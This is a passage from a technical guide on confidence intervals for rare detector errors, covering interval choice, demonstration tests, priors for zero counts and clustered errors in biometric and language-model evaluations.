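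When there are few errors, each one has a large effect on the bound. If a tester examines the only false alarm, decides that the trial was mislabelled and drops it, the bound falls by more than a third. The correction may be right, but a tester who rechecks only the errors can remove some without finding any that were missed. Rechecking a sample of the apparently correct decisions as well makes the correction fairer.

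### Four intervals for the same counts

Many reports give a two-sided interval instead of an upper bound, and there are several ways to calculate the interval. In the formulas below, p̂ is the observed rate *k* ÷ *N*, and *z* is again 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The *Wald interval* is the textbook interval described earlier:

p̂ ± *z* × √(p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ *N*)

It takes the standard deviation from the observed rate, so it has no width when there are no errors.

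The *Wilson interval* avoids this by testing each possible true rate *p* with the standard deviation that *p* itself implies. It contains every *p* for which

(p̂ − *p*)² ≤ *z*² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *N*

Solving this quadratic gives the two ends:

(*k* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*N* + *z*²) ± *z* ÷ (*N* + *z*²) × √(*N*p̂(1 − p̂) + *z*²/4)

With no errors, the interval runs from zero to *z*² ÷ (*N* + *z*²), or about 3.84 ÷ *N*.

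The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower end is the rate at which *k* or more errors would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would. Both ends are percentiles of beta distributions, a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the value below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, the interval is

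B(0.025; *k*, *N* − *k* + 1) to B(0.975; *k* + 1, *N* − *k*)

with a lower end of zero when *k* is zero.

The *Jeffreys interval* comes from Bayesian statistics but often works well by the standard of coverage:

B(0.025; *k* + ½, *N* − *k* + ½) to B(0.975; *k* + ½, *N* − *k* + ½)

Here too the lower end is set to zero when there are no errors. The table shows all four intervals for 30,000 non-target trials. Its last two columns show how often each interval would contain the true rate, calculated from the Poisson distribution, if the test were expected to produce three errors or 30.

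| 95% interval | 0 errors | 3 errors | 30 errors | Coverage, 3 expected | Coverage, 30 expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.0013% to 0.0213% | 0.064% to 0.136% | 79.7% | 93.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.0128% | 0.0034% to 0.0294% | 0.070% to 0.143% | 96.6% | 94.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 0.0123% | 0.0021% to 0.0292% | 0.067% to 0.143% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 0.0084% | 0.0028% to 0.0267% | 0.069% to 0.141% | 91.7% | 95.6% |

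With 30 errors, the choice of interval hardly matters. With three, the Wald interval includes negative rates, which are impossible, and its upper end is well below those of the other intervals. With no errors, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the tester knew the rate exactly.

For zero errors, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 3.69 ÷ *N*, while the Rule of 3 gives 3 ÷ *N*. The Clopper-Pearson limit is higher because the interval allows 2.5% at each end, whereas the Rule of 3 puts the whole 5% at the top. Either figure is correct if the tester says which one it is. A tester who only wants to know how high the detector's error rate could be doesn't need a lower limit and can use the one-sided bound of 3 ÷ *N*.

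Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for tests of up to 40 trials, and the simpler Agresti-Coull interval for longer tests. At 95% confidence, Agresti-Coull amounts to adding two errors and two correct decisions to the data and then using the Wald formula. This advice suits error rates in general better than very rare errors. After no errors in 30,000 trials, the upper end of the Agresti-Coull interval is 0.0155%, about a quarter higher than Clopper-Pearson's. In the table above, Clopper-Pearson's upper end is no higher than Wilson's for any of the three counts. Its extra width is all at the lower end, which doesn't matter to a cautious buyer concerned with how high the error rate could be.

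The recommended intervals also have low coverage at some error rates near zero. After one error, the lower end of Wilson's interval is about 0.18 ÷ *N*. If the true expected number of errors is just below 0.18, every test with an error gives an interval entirely above the true rate, so coverage is 83.8%, the share of tests with no errors. These failures all overstate the error rate, so they would not lead anyone to buy a bad detector. Brown and colleagues correct them by substituting exact lower limits after one, two or three errors. They find that without this correction, Wilson's coverage in long tests can still drop to 92% when the expected number of errors is one or more.

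The Jeffreys interval has a more dangerous weakness. After no errors, its upper limit is about 2.5 ÷ *N*, but a detector with an expected count of 2.5 errors has an 8% chance of making none, over three times the 2.5% that the interval should allow. Brown and colleagues' modified version replaces this limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit. For a claim based on zero errors, Clopper-Pearson or the exact one-sided bound is therefore the safest choice.

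### Small tests of language models

Researchers who test language models have recently returned to this problem because many of their specialised tests contain fewer than 100 questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, studied intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies the bell-curve approximation. For right-or-wrong answers, these are Wald intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions).

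With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% coverage even in the smaller tests. The same failures occurred with real data as in the simulations. On a 20-question test of tool use, some of the Wald intervals extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

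The figure of 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and few of the simulated models had low error rates, so it overstates the Wald interval's coverage when errors are rare. For a model with an error rate of 1%, the binomial distribution gives a coverage of only 63% at 100 questions, mainly because 37% of such tests contain no errors.

Other recent work also rarely covers rare errors. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) covers every test size up to 1,000 trials, but its lowest rate is 1%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests of 10 to 250 texts with true success rates from 50% to 95%. With fewer than 50 texts and a high success rate, the Wald interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes as low as 60%. The Clopper-Pearson interval's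 coverage never fell below 95%. Anglin also searched informally for psychology articles that report the performance of language models as classifiers, and found that fewer than half gave any measure of uncertainty.

A popular alternative is the *bootstrap*, which draws many new samples from the observed trials, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. It fails for the same reason as the Wald interval, because if the test contains no errors, neither does any new sample, and the interval has no width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals overconfident almost everywhere in simulated tests of up to 100 items, and recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong data. Anglin's remedy is to add one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. This helps with measures such as the F1 score, which combines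 two rates and has no simple interval, but a plain error rate doesn't need it.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, is a good example of how to report small counts. Human raters found 13 failures to meet a minimum safety standard in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. For the model Claude, they found 3 in 90, with an interval of 0.69% to 9.43%, so the upper limit is nearly fourteen times the lower. The Wald interval for the same count would have had an upper limit of 7.0%.

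*PresenceBench* also compared two ways of running the models, which produced six failures in 72 cases and one in 72. Although one failure rate is six times the other, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, running from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. *PresenceBench* draws no conclusion about which way is safer, and seven failures in total are too few to support one.

### Tests that a detector must pass

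Sometimes a buyer or regulator wants only proof that the error rate is below a limit, not an estimate of the rate. The tester then fixes the number of trials and the maximum number of errors, and the detector passes if it does not exceed that maximum. To demonstrate a rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, the tester divides the upper bound on the expected number of errors by 0.001 to get the number of trials. With no errors allowed, this gives 3,000 trials, which Iyer also calculates.

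A detector with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% passes any of these tests only about 5% of the time, as the buyer intends, but a better detector can also fail.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed, rounded | Chance of passing, true rate 0.05% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 98% |
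| 10 | 17,000 | 76% | over 99% |

The error-free test needs the fewest trials, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would fail it 78% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true rate of about 0.0035%, nearly 30 times lower than the limit. Allowing some errors requires more trials but makes the test less likely to fail a good detector. With the 30,000 non-target trials in the running example, the tester could allow 20 false alarms, and the detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass 92% of the time.

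The number of trials to run depends on how serious a wrongful failure would be. A vendor whose detector is far better than the limit can take the short test with little risk. If the true rate is likely to be only half the limit, 3,000 trials are mostly a waste, because the detector will probably fail and the failure would reveal little about it.

Here too, the tester has to choose the plan before seeing any results. If a test of 3,000 trials continues to 4,740 after one error and to 6,300 after a second, a detector with a true error rate of exactly 0.1% passes 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Repeating the whole test raises the chance further. If a vendor tests the same detector ten times, with 3,000 new trials each time and no errors allowed, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once, and a buyer who sees only that pass cannot tell that there were other tests. Extensions are legitimate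 if the plan includes them from the start and sets stricter limits at each stage to offset the extra chances of passing.

### What a prior adds when the count is zero

None of these methods uses anything the tester knew before the test. Bayesian statistics does, through a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each error rate is before the data arrive. The data turn it into a *posterior*, which describes how plausible each rate is afterwards. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior the arithmetic is simple. After *k* errors in *N* trials, the posterior is

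Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *N* − *k*)

and its mean is (*a* + *k*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *N*). The prior therefore acts like earlier data containing *a* errors in *a* + *b* trials. From the posterior the tester can read off a best estimate as well as an upper limit, which the Rule of 3 cannot provide.

But when *k* is zero, the only errors counted in the posterior are the *a* imaginary ones from the prior. The table shows the result after no false alarms in 30,000 trials.

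| Prior | Imaginary data | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | ½ error in 1 trial | 0.0017% | 0.0064% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 error in 2 trials | 0.0033% | 0.0100% |
| Beta(1, 999) | 1 error in 1,000 trials | 0.0032% | 0.0097% |
| Beta(3, 2,997) | 3 errors in 3,000 trials | 0.0091% | 0.0191% |

The last two priors both have a mean of 0.1%, but their estimates differ almost threefold. The Jeffreys and uniform priors, which statisticians often choose to avoid influencing the result, give estimates that differ by a factor of two. With 30 false alarms instead of none, all four posterior means would lie between 0.100% and 0.103%.

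Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) conclude in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, so the analyst should use one that reflects real knowledge. The uniform prior gives even odds that the error rate is above 50%, which nobody believes of a working detector. In their example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The Rule of 3 gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. This prior is a Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution, and the resulting posterior has a mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

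The prior is worth only 28 patients, but it makes a strong assumption. With *a* = 0.042, it gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million before anyone has received the agent. A Beta prior with the same mean and *a* = 1 would give an upper limit of 0.36%, more than three times as high. A doctor who agreed about the average risk could therefore reasonably reject the 0.11% limit.

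Their argument is stronger when the error rate is used in another calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. By Bayes' rule, the child's chance of having the disorder is 100% if the false-positive rate is set to the observed zero, but 1.7% if it is set to the Rule of 3 limit of 0.023%.

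The Rule of 3's upper limit, though meant to be cautious, makes the disease look unlikely, because a higher false-positive rate means that a positive result is more likely to be false. Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, which gives a posterior mean false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000. With that rate, the chance of disease after a positive result is 5.3%, three times the figure from the Rule of 3.

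A decision like this one needs an estimate, which requires a prior when the test has produced no errors. A sceptical buyer, however, has no reason to share the vendor's prior. The vendor can first give the number of errors, the number of trials and the exact bound, and then show how the answer changes under two or three priors the buyer might accept.

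## Checking whether the errors are independent

The methods for small counts, like the Rule of 30, treat every trial as independent. But testers rarely recruit a new person for every trial, and errors on the same person's trials tend to have the same cause. Suppose a laboratory tests a speaker recogniser on ten recordings from each of 100 people, and one of them has a hoarse voice that the recogniser cannot handle. That person alone may account for ten misses, whereas in a test with one recording from each of 1,000 people, a hoarse speaker can account for only one. Both tests have 1,000 target trials and the same expected miss rate, but the result of the first depends much more on who happened to volunteer.

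This is why Mansfield and Wayman consider the Rule of 30 over-optimistic. They write that, strictly speaking, the running example would need 3,000 enrolled people and 30,000 impostors. Hardly any laboratory can recruit that many, so testers need to know how much information they lose by using the same people repeatedly.

### Goats, lambs and wolves

Speech researchers have long called people "sheep" if their systems recognise them easily and "goats" if they don't. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues used NIST's 1998 evaluation to test whether such differences were real. To describe false alarms, they added "lambs", speakers whom other people can easily imitate, and "wolves", speakers whose voices the recogniser often accepts as someone else's.

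Differences between telephones could look like differences between speakers, so the analysis used only women recorded through one type of microphone. This left 535 target trials from 154 speakers. The official test had compared each recording with only ten speakers, too few to study lambs and wolves, so MIT Lincoln Laboratory reran its system to compare every recording with every speaker. This gave 399,462 non-target trials from 240 speakers.

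If all speakers were equally easy to recognise, their average scores would differ only by chance. Two statistical tests rejected this hypothesis at the 1% level for the 39 speakers with at least five target trials. Similar tests confirmed that speakers also differed in how lamb-like and wolf-like they were. Lambs tended slightly to be wolves as well (a correlation of about 0.26), but goats showed no tendency to be either. A tester who finds misses spread evenly over the speakers therefore still has to check how the false alarms are spread.

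Doddington and colleagues then ranked the 39 speakers from most to least goat-like. The top quarter accounted for 75% of the misses. This figure is weaker evidence than the tests, for two reasons. First, it probably rests on very few misses. The other 115 speakers supplied at least one target trial each, so the 39 supplied at most 420. The threshold used had a miss rate of 1%, which implies only about four misses, so 75% could mean three of them. Second, the ranking used the same scores that produced the misses, which would move speakers with misses towards the top even if all 39 were equally easy to recognise.

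The same paper mentions a study of the 1997 evaluation in which different random selections of speakers changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of nine at a fixed miss rate. It also warns that speakers probably lie on a continuum rather than forming distinct species, and that some of the differences may come from the telephone a person uses. The cause hardly matters when counting errors, because the same person's trials tend to fail together either way.

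### The design effect

Suppose *n* people make *m* target trials each, and each person has their own miss rate. Across people, these rates have a mean of *p* and a variance of σ². Mansfield and Wayman give the variance of the observed miss rate as

σ² ÷ *n* + (*p*(1 − *p*) − σ²) ÷ (*mn*)

Only more people can reduce the first term, while more trials of any kind reduce the second.

The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two trials by the same person. It equals σ² ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)). At ρ = 0 everyone has the same miss rate, and at ρ = 1 each person either always fails or never does. Replacing σ² with ρ*p*(1 − *p*) turns the formula into

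*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*mn*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The part before the multiplication sign is the ordinary binomial variance for *mn* independent trials. The part after it is the *design effect*, which Anglin traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Dividing the number of errors by the design effect gives the *effective error count*, the number of independent errors that would provide as much information.

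In the running example, suppose 300 people each supply ten of the 3,000 target trials, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The expected 30 misses carry as much information as about 11 independent ones, and the 90% band widens from 30% to about 50%. The table shows other ways of collecting 3,000 trials with the same correlation.

| People | Trials each | Design effect | Effective misses out of 30 | 90% band |
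|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 30 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.4 | 21 | 36% |
| 300 | 10 | 2.8 | 11 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 6.8 | 4 | 78% |

With a mean miss rate of 1%, even a correlation of 0.2 implies that people's miss rates have a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Most people would almost never be missed and a few would be missed often.

However many trials a person makes, they give no more information than 1 ÷ ρ independent trials, which is five when ρ is 0.2. The 300 people's trials are therefore equivalent to at most 1,500 independent trials, or about 15 effective misses, and the band cannot get narrower than 42%. With ten trials per person, the tester needs 84 actual misses to reach 30 effective ones, which means 8,400 trials and 840 people.

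Repeated trials can still be a good choice when effort is limited. Mansfield and Wayman compare two tests that take about the same effort. In the first, 240 volunteers enrol and make one attempt each. In the second, 200 volunteers enrol and make three attempts on each of two later visits. With ρ = 0.2, the second test's 1,200 attempts are equivalent to 600 independent ones. The second test is better unless ρ is above 0.8. Spreading a person's attempts over different days or different fingers can lower the correlation.

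After the test, nobody has to guess ρ. If everyone made the same number of trials, with *pᵢ* as person *i*'s observed miss rate and p̂ as the overall one, the estimated variance is

Σ(*pᵢ* − p̂)² ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1))

This formula uses the number of people. Mansfield and Wayman warn that some testers have wrongly put the number of attempts into the simpler formula, which is meant for one attempt per person.

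### Comparing everyone with everyone

Non-target trials are much easier to obtain than target trials in speaker or face recognition, because the tester can compare each person's sample with everyone else's. Comparing every pair among 300 people yields 44,850 non-target trials, but only 150 are possible if no two trials may share a person. Mansfield and Wayman accept that trials sharing a person are dependent, but they recommend using all pairs because the estimate remains unbiased and is more precise than one from a random selection of pairs. They exclude comparisons between two fingers of the same person, because those fingers resemble each other more than strangers' fingers do.

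The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of people, but the information grows more slowly. Adding one wolf to a test of 300 people adds 300 pairs, and many of them could produce false alarms for the same reason. Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, derive the variance of the false-alarm rate for this design. With *G* people and one sample each, their formula is equivalent to

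*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (number of pairs) × (1 + 2(*G* − 2)*c*)

where *p* is now the false-alarm rate and *c* is the correlation between two trials that share one person. Each pair shares a person with 2(*G* − 2) other pairs, so even a tiny correlation adds up. The next table uses a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a *c* of 0.002. That would be the correlation if people's individual false-alarm rates had a standard deviation of 0.14% around the mean of 0.1%.

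| People | Pairs | Expected false alarms | Effective false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31,125 | 31 | 16 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 125 | 42 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 500 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 1,999 | 222 |

The number of trials grows 64-fold from the first row to the last, but the effective count grows only 14-fold. In a very large test, doubling the number of people quadruples the trials but only about doubles the effective count. A tester who applies the Rule of 30 to the raw count in the last row would claim a band of about 4%, when the correct figure is 11%.

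### The shortage of false alarms in 2010

Cross-comparison became necessary in NIST's 2010 evaluation because NIST had raised β, the relative weight on false alarms, about a hundredfold. *The 2010 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation (SRE10)* (Martin and Greenberg, 2010) reports that the optimal threshold under the new weights typically had a false-alarm rate between 0.01% and 0.1%. At 0.1%, the Rule of 30 requires 30,000 non-target trials, and NIST's original lists had about that many or more in each test condition, but at 0.01% it requires 300,000.

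The original list for ordinary telephone speech had 29,665 non-target trials, enough for about 30 expected false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% but only three at 0.01%. When the participating laboratories asked for more trials, NIST responded with extended lists that included all possible pairs of speakers and aimed at 300,000 non-target trials per condition. The telephone condition grew to 408,950 non-target trials, or about 41 expected false alarms at 0.01%. The core test as a whole grew from 570,176 trials to 6,451,524.

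The extra trials came from pairing existing recordings in new ways, so they added few new voices, if any. The main collection had 430 speakers, who can form at most 92,235 pairs. If all the telephone trials came from that collection, the average pair of speakers appeared in more than four of them. The 41 expected false alarms therefore provided less information than 41 independent ones would have, though NIST's slides don't include an estimate of how much less.

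Agnitio, Brno University of Technology and CRIM met the same shortage while preparing their joint entry, as their *ABC System description for NIST SRE 2010* (2010) explains. NIST's 2008 trial lists yielded very few false alarms at the new threshold, and sometimes none, so the team built longer lists from the 2008 recordings, aiming for more than 30 false alarms at the threshold with the lowest cost. The list for telephone speech had 1,228 target trials and 2,569,689 non-target trials. The longer lists were enough for single systems, but some combinations of systems were so accurate that they still produced fewer than 30 false alarms. On the telephone list, that would mean a false-alarm rate below about 0.0012%.

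The longer lists also multiplied the effect of labelling mistakes. In the 2008 data, some people had two identification numbers. Comparing such a person's recordings across the two numbers produces target trials labelled as non-target, which a good recogniser accepts. If each number has ten recordings, one such person can add 100 spurious false alarms, each with 1,000 times the weight of a miss. The team built a detector for duplicate numbers, listened to several of the most suspicious pairs and removed some of the top-scoring pairs. The DET curves for men changed dramatically. The team concedes that it may also have removed some genuine non-target trials with high scores, which would make the remaining false-alarm rate look too low.

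Brümmer and de Villiers, who belonged to this team, ask in a footnote whether different scores from the same speaker are independent. They leave the question open but report that the Rule of 30 worked well for them in practice. One possible reason is that dependence does less harm at strict thresholds. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, false alarms that shared a person were less correlated when the false-alarm rate was lower. One team's experience is no guarantee, since by "worked well" they mean that the results were sensible, which is a looser standard than measured coverage.

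### Intervals that allow for repeated people

The simplest remedy is to keep one trial per person. The ordinary formulas then apply, but this discards useful data. With 300 people and a miss rate of 1%, the tester would expect three misses, compared with about 11 effective misses if all ten trials per person were kept. Mansfield and Wayman see little merit in discarding trials, except perhaps for tests of systems already in use. It makes more sense for very large collections, where Fogliato and colleagues note that a tester can choose pairs that don't overlap.

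A less wasteful remedy is to adjust the Wilson interval. The tester estimates the variance of the error rate from the differences between people, and then finds the number of independent trials that would have the same variance:

*N*\* = p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ estimated variance

Putting *N*\* in place of *N* in the ordinary Wilson formula gives the adjusted interval. In the running example with ρ = 0.2, *N*\* is about 1,071, and the 95% interval for an observed miss rate of 1% widens from 0.70%–1.42% to 0.56%–1.79%.

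When there are no errors, the estimated variance is zero and the formula for *N*\* cannot be used. Fogliato and colleagues therefore keep *N*\* at or above the number of people for misses, and at or above half that number for false alarms. The same caution applies to the Rule of 3. If 300 people make ten trials each without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3 ÷ 300, or 1%, however correlated each person's trials are. The usual bound of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%, assumes that those trials are independent.

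The third remedy is a bootstrap that draws people at random instead of trials. This is straightforward for misses, because each target trial involves one person. A non-target trial involves two people, and researchers have proposed several ways to deal with that.

Fogliato and colleagues compared six methods on simulated data with known error rates. Most of their tests had 50 simulated people with five images each, which gives 500 pairs of images of the same person and 30,625 pairs of different people. The table summarises how well the intervals covered the true rate.

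| Method | What it does | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wilson | Treats all pairs as independent | Too narrow at 1% and 10% | Too narrow |
| Adjusted Wilson | Uses the effective number of trials | Close to the stated level | Close to the stated level |
| Subsets bootstrap | Draws people and keeps every comparison of each | Good at 1% and 10%, far too narrow at 0.1% | Too narrow |
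| Two-level bootstrap | Draws people, then redraws their comparisons | Slightly too wide at 1% and 10%, far too narrow at 0.1% | Too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | Draws people and keeps the comparisons between them | Good at 1% and 10%, far too narrow at 0.1% | Good at 1%, too wide at 0.1% |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | Gives each person a random weight of 0 or 2 and multiplies the two weights for each pair | Good at 1% and 10%, far too narrow at 0.1% | Good at 1%, too wide at 0.1% |

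At a miss rate of 0.1%, the 500 pairs produce an average of 0.5 misses. Most of the simulated tests therefore have no misses, and the bootstraps fail as they do for any error-free test.

The subsets bootstrap fails for false alarms even when there are plenty of them. It draws one person in each pair at random but leaves the other fixed, so it reproduces only the variation from the person it draws. In a large test, it captures about a quarter of the true variance, according to the formula of Fogliato and colleagues. Its intervals are therefore about half as wide as they should be, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 67% of the time.

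The ordinary Wilson interval understates the uncertainty more as the number of people increases, because its width shrinks with the number of pairs, while the true uncertainty shrinks only with the number of people. In one simulated comparison of two equally accurate algorithms, the ordinary Wilson interval, the subsets bootstrap and the two-level bootstrap could have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse.

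Fogliato and colleagues also tested the methods on real photographs, repeatedly drawing 50 people from MORPH, a collection of about 400,000 police photographs. For a miss rate of 1%, the intervals from every method, including the adjusted Wilson interval, contained the true rate too rarely. They suggest that photographs of different people taken on the same day may share a camera, background or lighting, which would make errors on different people dependent. They also had to estimate the "true" rates from limited data. They still recommend the adjusted Wilson interval in general, and the vertex or double-or-nothing bootstrap when errors are plentiful. They advise strongly against the other three methods.

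### NIST's bootstrap studies

Researchers at NIST give different advice. In *Data Dependency on Measurement Uncertainties in Speaker Recognition Evaluation*, Wu, Martin and colleagues acknowledged that their earlier bootstrap work had assumed independent data, and they replaced it with a two-layer bootstrap. This method groups the scores by the speaker whose voice trained the model, draws groups at random, and then draws scores within each group.

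In *Measurement Uncertainties of Three Score Distributions and Two Thresholds with Data Dependency*, Wu, Martin and colleagues (2014) applied the two-layer method to 40 systems from NIST's 2012 evaluation. For the best system, the standard error of the detection cost was 0.000018 (1% of the cost) when all scores were treated as independent and 0.000172 (9%) with the two-layer method.

Dependence probably accounts for most, but not all, of this increase. The two-layer method needed groups of equal size, so Wu and colleagues discarded about half the scores. They allow for this with a factor of √2, which still leaves a more than sixfold difference. But discarding scores also reduced the number of speakers, from 394 to 95 for the target scores and from 1,918 to 146 for one of the two sets of non-target scores. If information depends mainly on the number of speakers, these losses raised the standard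 error by a factor of more than √2.

One system in the study rejected every non-target trial at both thresholds. It had the smallest relative error of the 40 systems, 0.8%, mainly because it had no false alarms to resample.

Wu, Martin and colleagues later found, in *The Impact of Data Dependency on Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2017), that the two-layer method was more conservative than drawing only whole groups. Wu and Kacker still use it in *Statistical Analysis for Speaker Recognition Evaluation With Data Dependence* (2024). The method is close to the two-level bootstrap that Fogliato and colleagues reject.

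The NIST researchers compared the two-level method with simpler bootstraps on real scores, without knowing the correct standard error, and it is more cautious than those. Fogliato and colleagues knew the true rates in their simulations and found that it was not cautious enough for false alarms. Grouping by the training speaker captures the effect of lambs but not of wolves, who are the test speakers. For false alarms, the simulations are the better guide, and a tester should use a method that allows for both people in each pair. For misses, the disagreement matters little, because the method's intervals were slightly too wide except when misses were very rare.

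Wu and Kacker add that when two classifiers are tested on the same trials, a difficult speaker tends to lower both classifiers' results, so part of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between them. To measure this correlation, they draw the same speakers and scores for both classifiers in each round of the bootstrap. Ignoring the correlation makes real differences harder to detect.

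### Repeated answers from language models

In tests of language models, errors are often clustered by prompt rather than by person. Testers may sample many answers to one prompt or write dozens of prompts from one template. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one cluster, because they share a topic and a level of difficulty.

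Published correlations for repeated answers vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies when language models name individuals, collected 20 answers to each prompt and found a correlation of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers were worth 407 independent ones, still more than three times the number of prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming test. Unlimited runs of one problem would be worth between 1.05 and 1.7 independent runs by the 1 ÷ ρ limit.

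Repeated judgements can be almost as redundant. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same item ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A tester would usually learn more about the model's overall error rate by writing new prompts than by collecting ten answers to each prompt.

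Repetition can also make it unclear what an error rate refers to. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a published safety result in which 4 of 328 prompts failed. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts that fail is 0.33% to 3.09%. The developer had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many responses were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, and the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users, because responses are what they receive.

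The same paper cautions that putting an effective number of trials into a binomial formula is only an approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model instead, which lets each prompt have its own failure rate. The approximation is good enough for planning but doubtful when the effective number of errors is only a few.

Many researchers now use *clustered standard errors*, which measure uncertainty from the variation between clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the usual minimum for this method as about 50 clusters. According to the paper, with only 11 to 20 clusters, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

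Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals based on the bell curve failed on small tests in which several questions concern the same passage of text. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each passage has its own accuracy, and they knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative. The adjusted Wilson interval for misses addresses the same structure, with passages taking the place of people, though its published simulations are of image matching. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

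Some tests of language models resemble cross-comparison. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models 116 survey questions, pairing each with up to 2,700 invented biographies, for up to 313,200 answers. Because two answers can share a question or a biography, the paper clustered its standard errors by both. The large effects remained statistically significant, but several small ones for race and age did not.

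Correcting for clusters can also be a mistake. In *Who Gets Named*, every model answered the same prompts, so a hard prompt affected all of them and its effect mostly cancelled out when they were compared. Multiplying the variance by the design effect would have made the differences between models look less certain than they were. The correction is appropriate for each model's own error rate and for comparisons between different sets of prompts.

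### Counting the sources of the errors

A simple first check is to count how many different people produced the errors, which requires access to the individual errors but no statistical software. In the running example, with 300 people and ten target trials each, 30 independent misses would come from about 29 people. If individual miss rates follow a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.2 would reduce that to about 16.

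A tally of errors per person also gives a rough effective error count:

(total errors)² ÷ (sum of each person's errors squared)

To get the effective count of errors, square the total number of errors and divide by the sum of the squares of each person's errors. This follows from Mansfield and Wayman's variance formula when only a small share of the people have any errors. Suppose ten people have one miss each, three have two, two have four and one has six. That makes 30 misses from 16 people. The squares add up to 10 + 12 + 32 + 36 = 90, so the effective count is 900 ÷ 90 = 10. If three people had ten misses each, the effective count would be 3.

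For false alarms, the tally should include both people in each trial. Thirty independent false alarms in a pool of 250 people would involve about 54 different people. If one voice appears in 20 of the 30, the tester should listen to those recordings first, because the speaker may be a wolf or may have two identification numbers.

The tally can show only the groupings that the tester has recorded. Thirty misses spread across 30 people can look independent even if 25 of them happened on the same afternoon with the same faulty microphone. It therefore helps to repeat the count by day, device and location or, for a language model, by template and source text.

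## Setting thresholds and calibrating scores with few errors

Before a test can measure the error rate at a threshold, someone has to choose that threshold, usually from a *calibration set* of labelled data kept apart from the test set. Suppose the goal is a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and the calibration set has 30,000 non-target trials. The obvious choice is the 30th highest non-target score, since 30 of the 30,000 trials, or 0.1%, score at least that high. The exact values of the 29,970 lower scores don't affect this choice, so the threshold depends on a few unusual trials at the top, and another calibration set would contain different ones.

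### How far a chosen threshold misses its goal

Let the threshold be the *k*-th highest of *n* non-target scores. Its true false-alarm rate is the share of all future non-target trials that would score at or above it.

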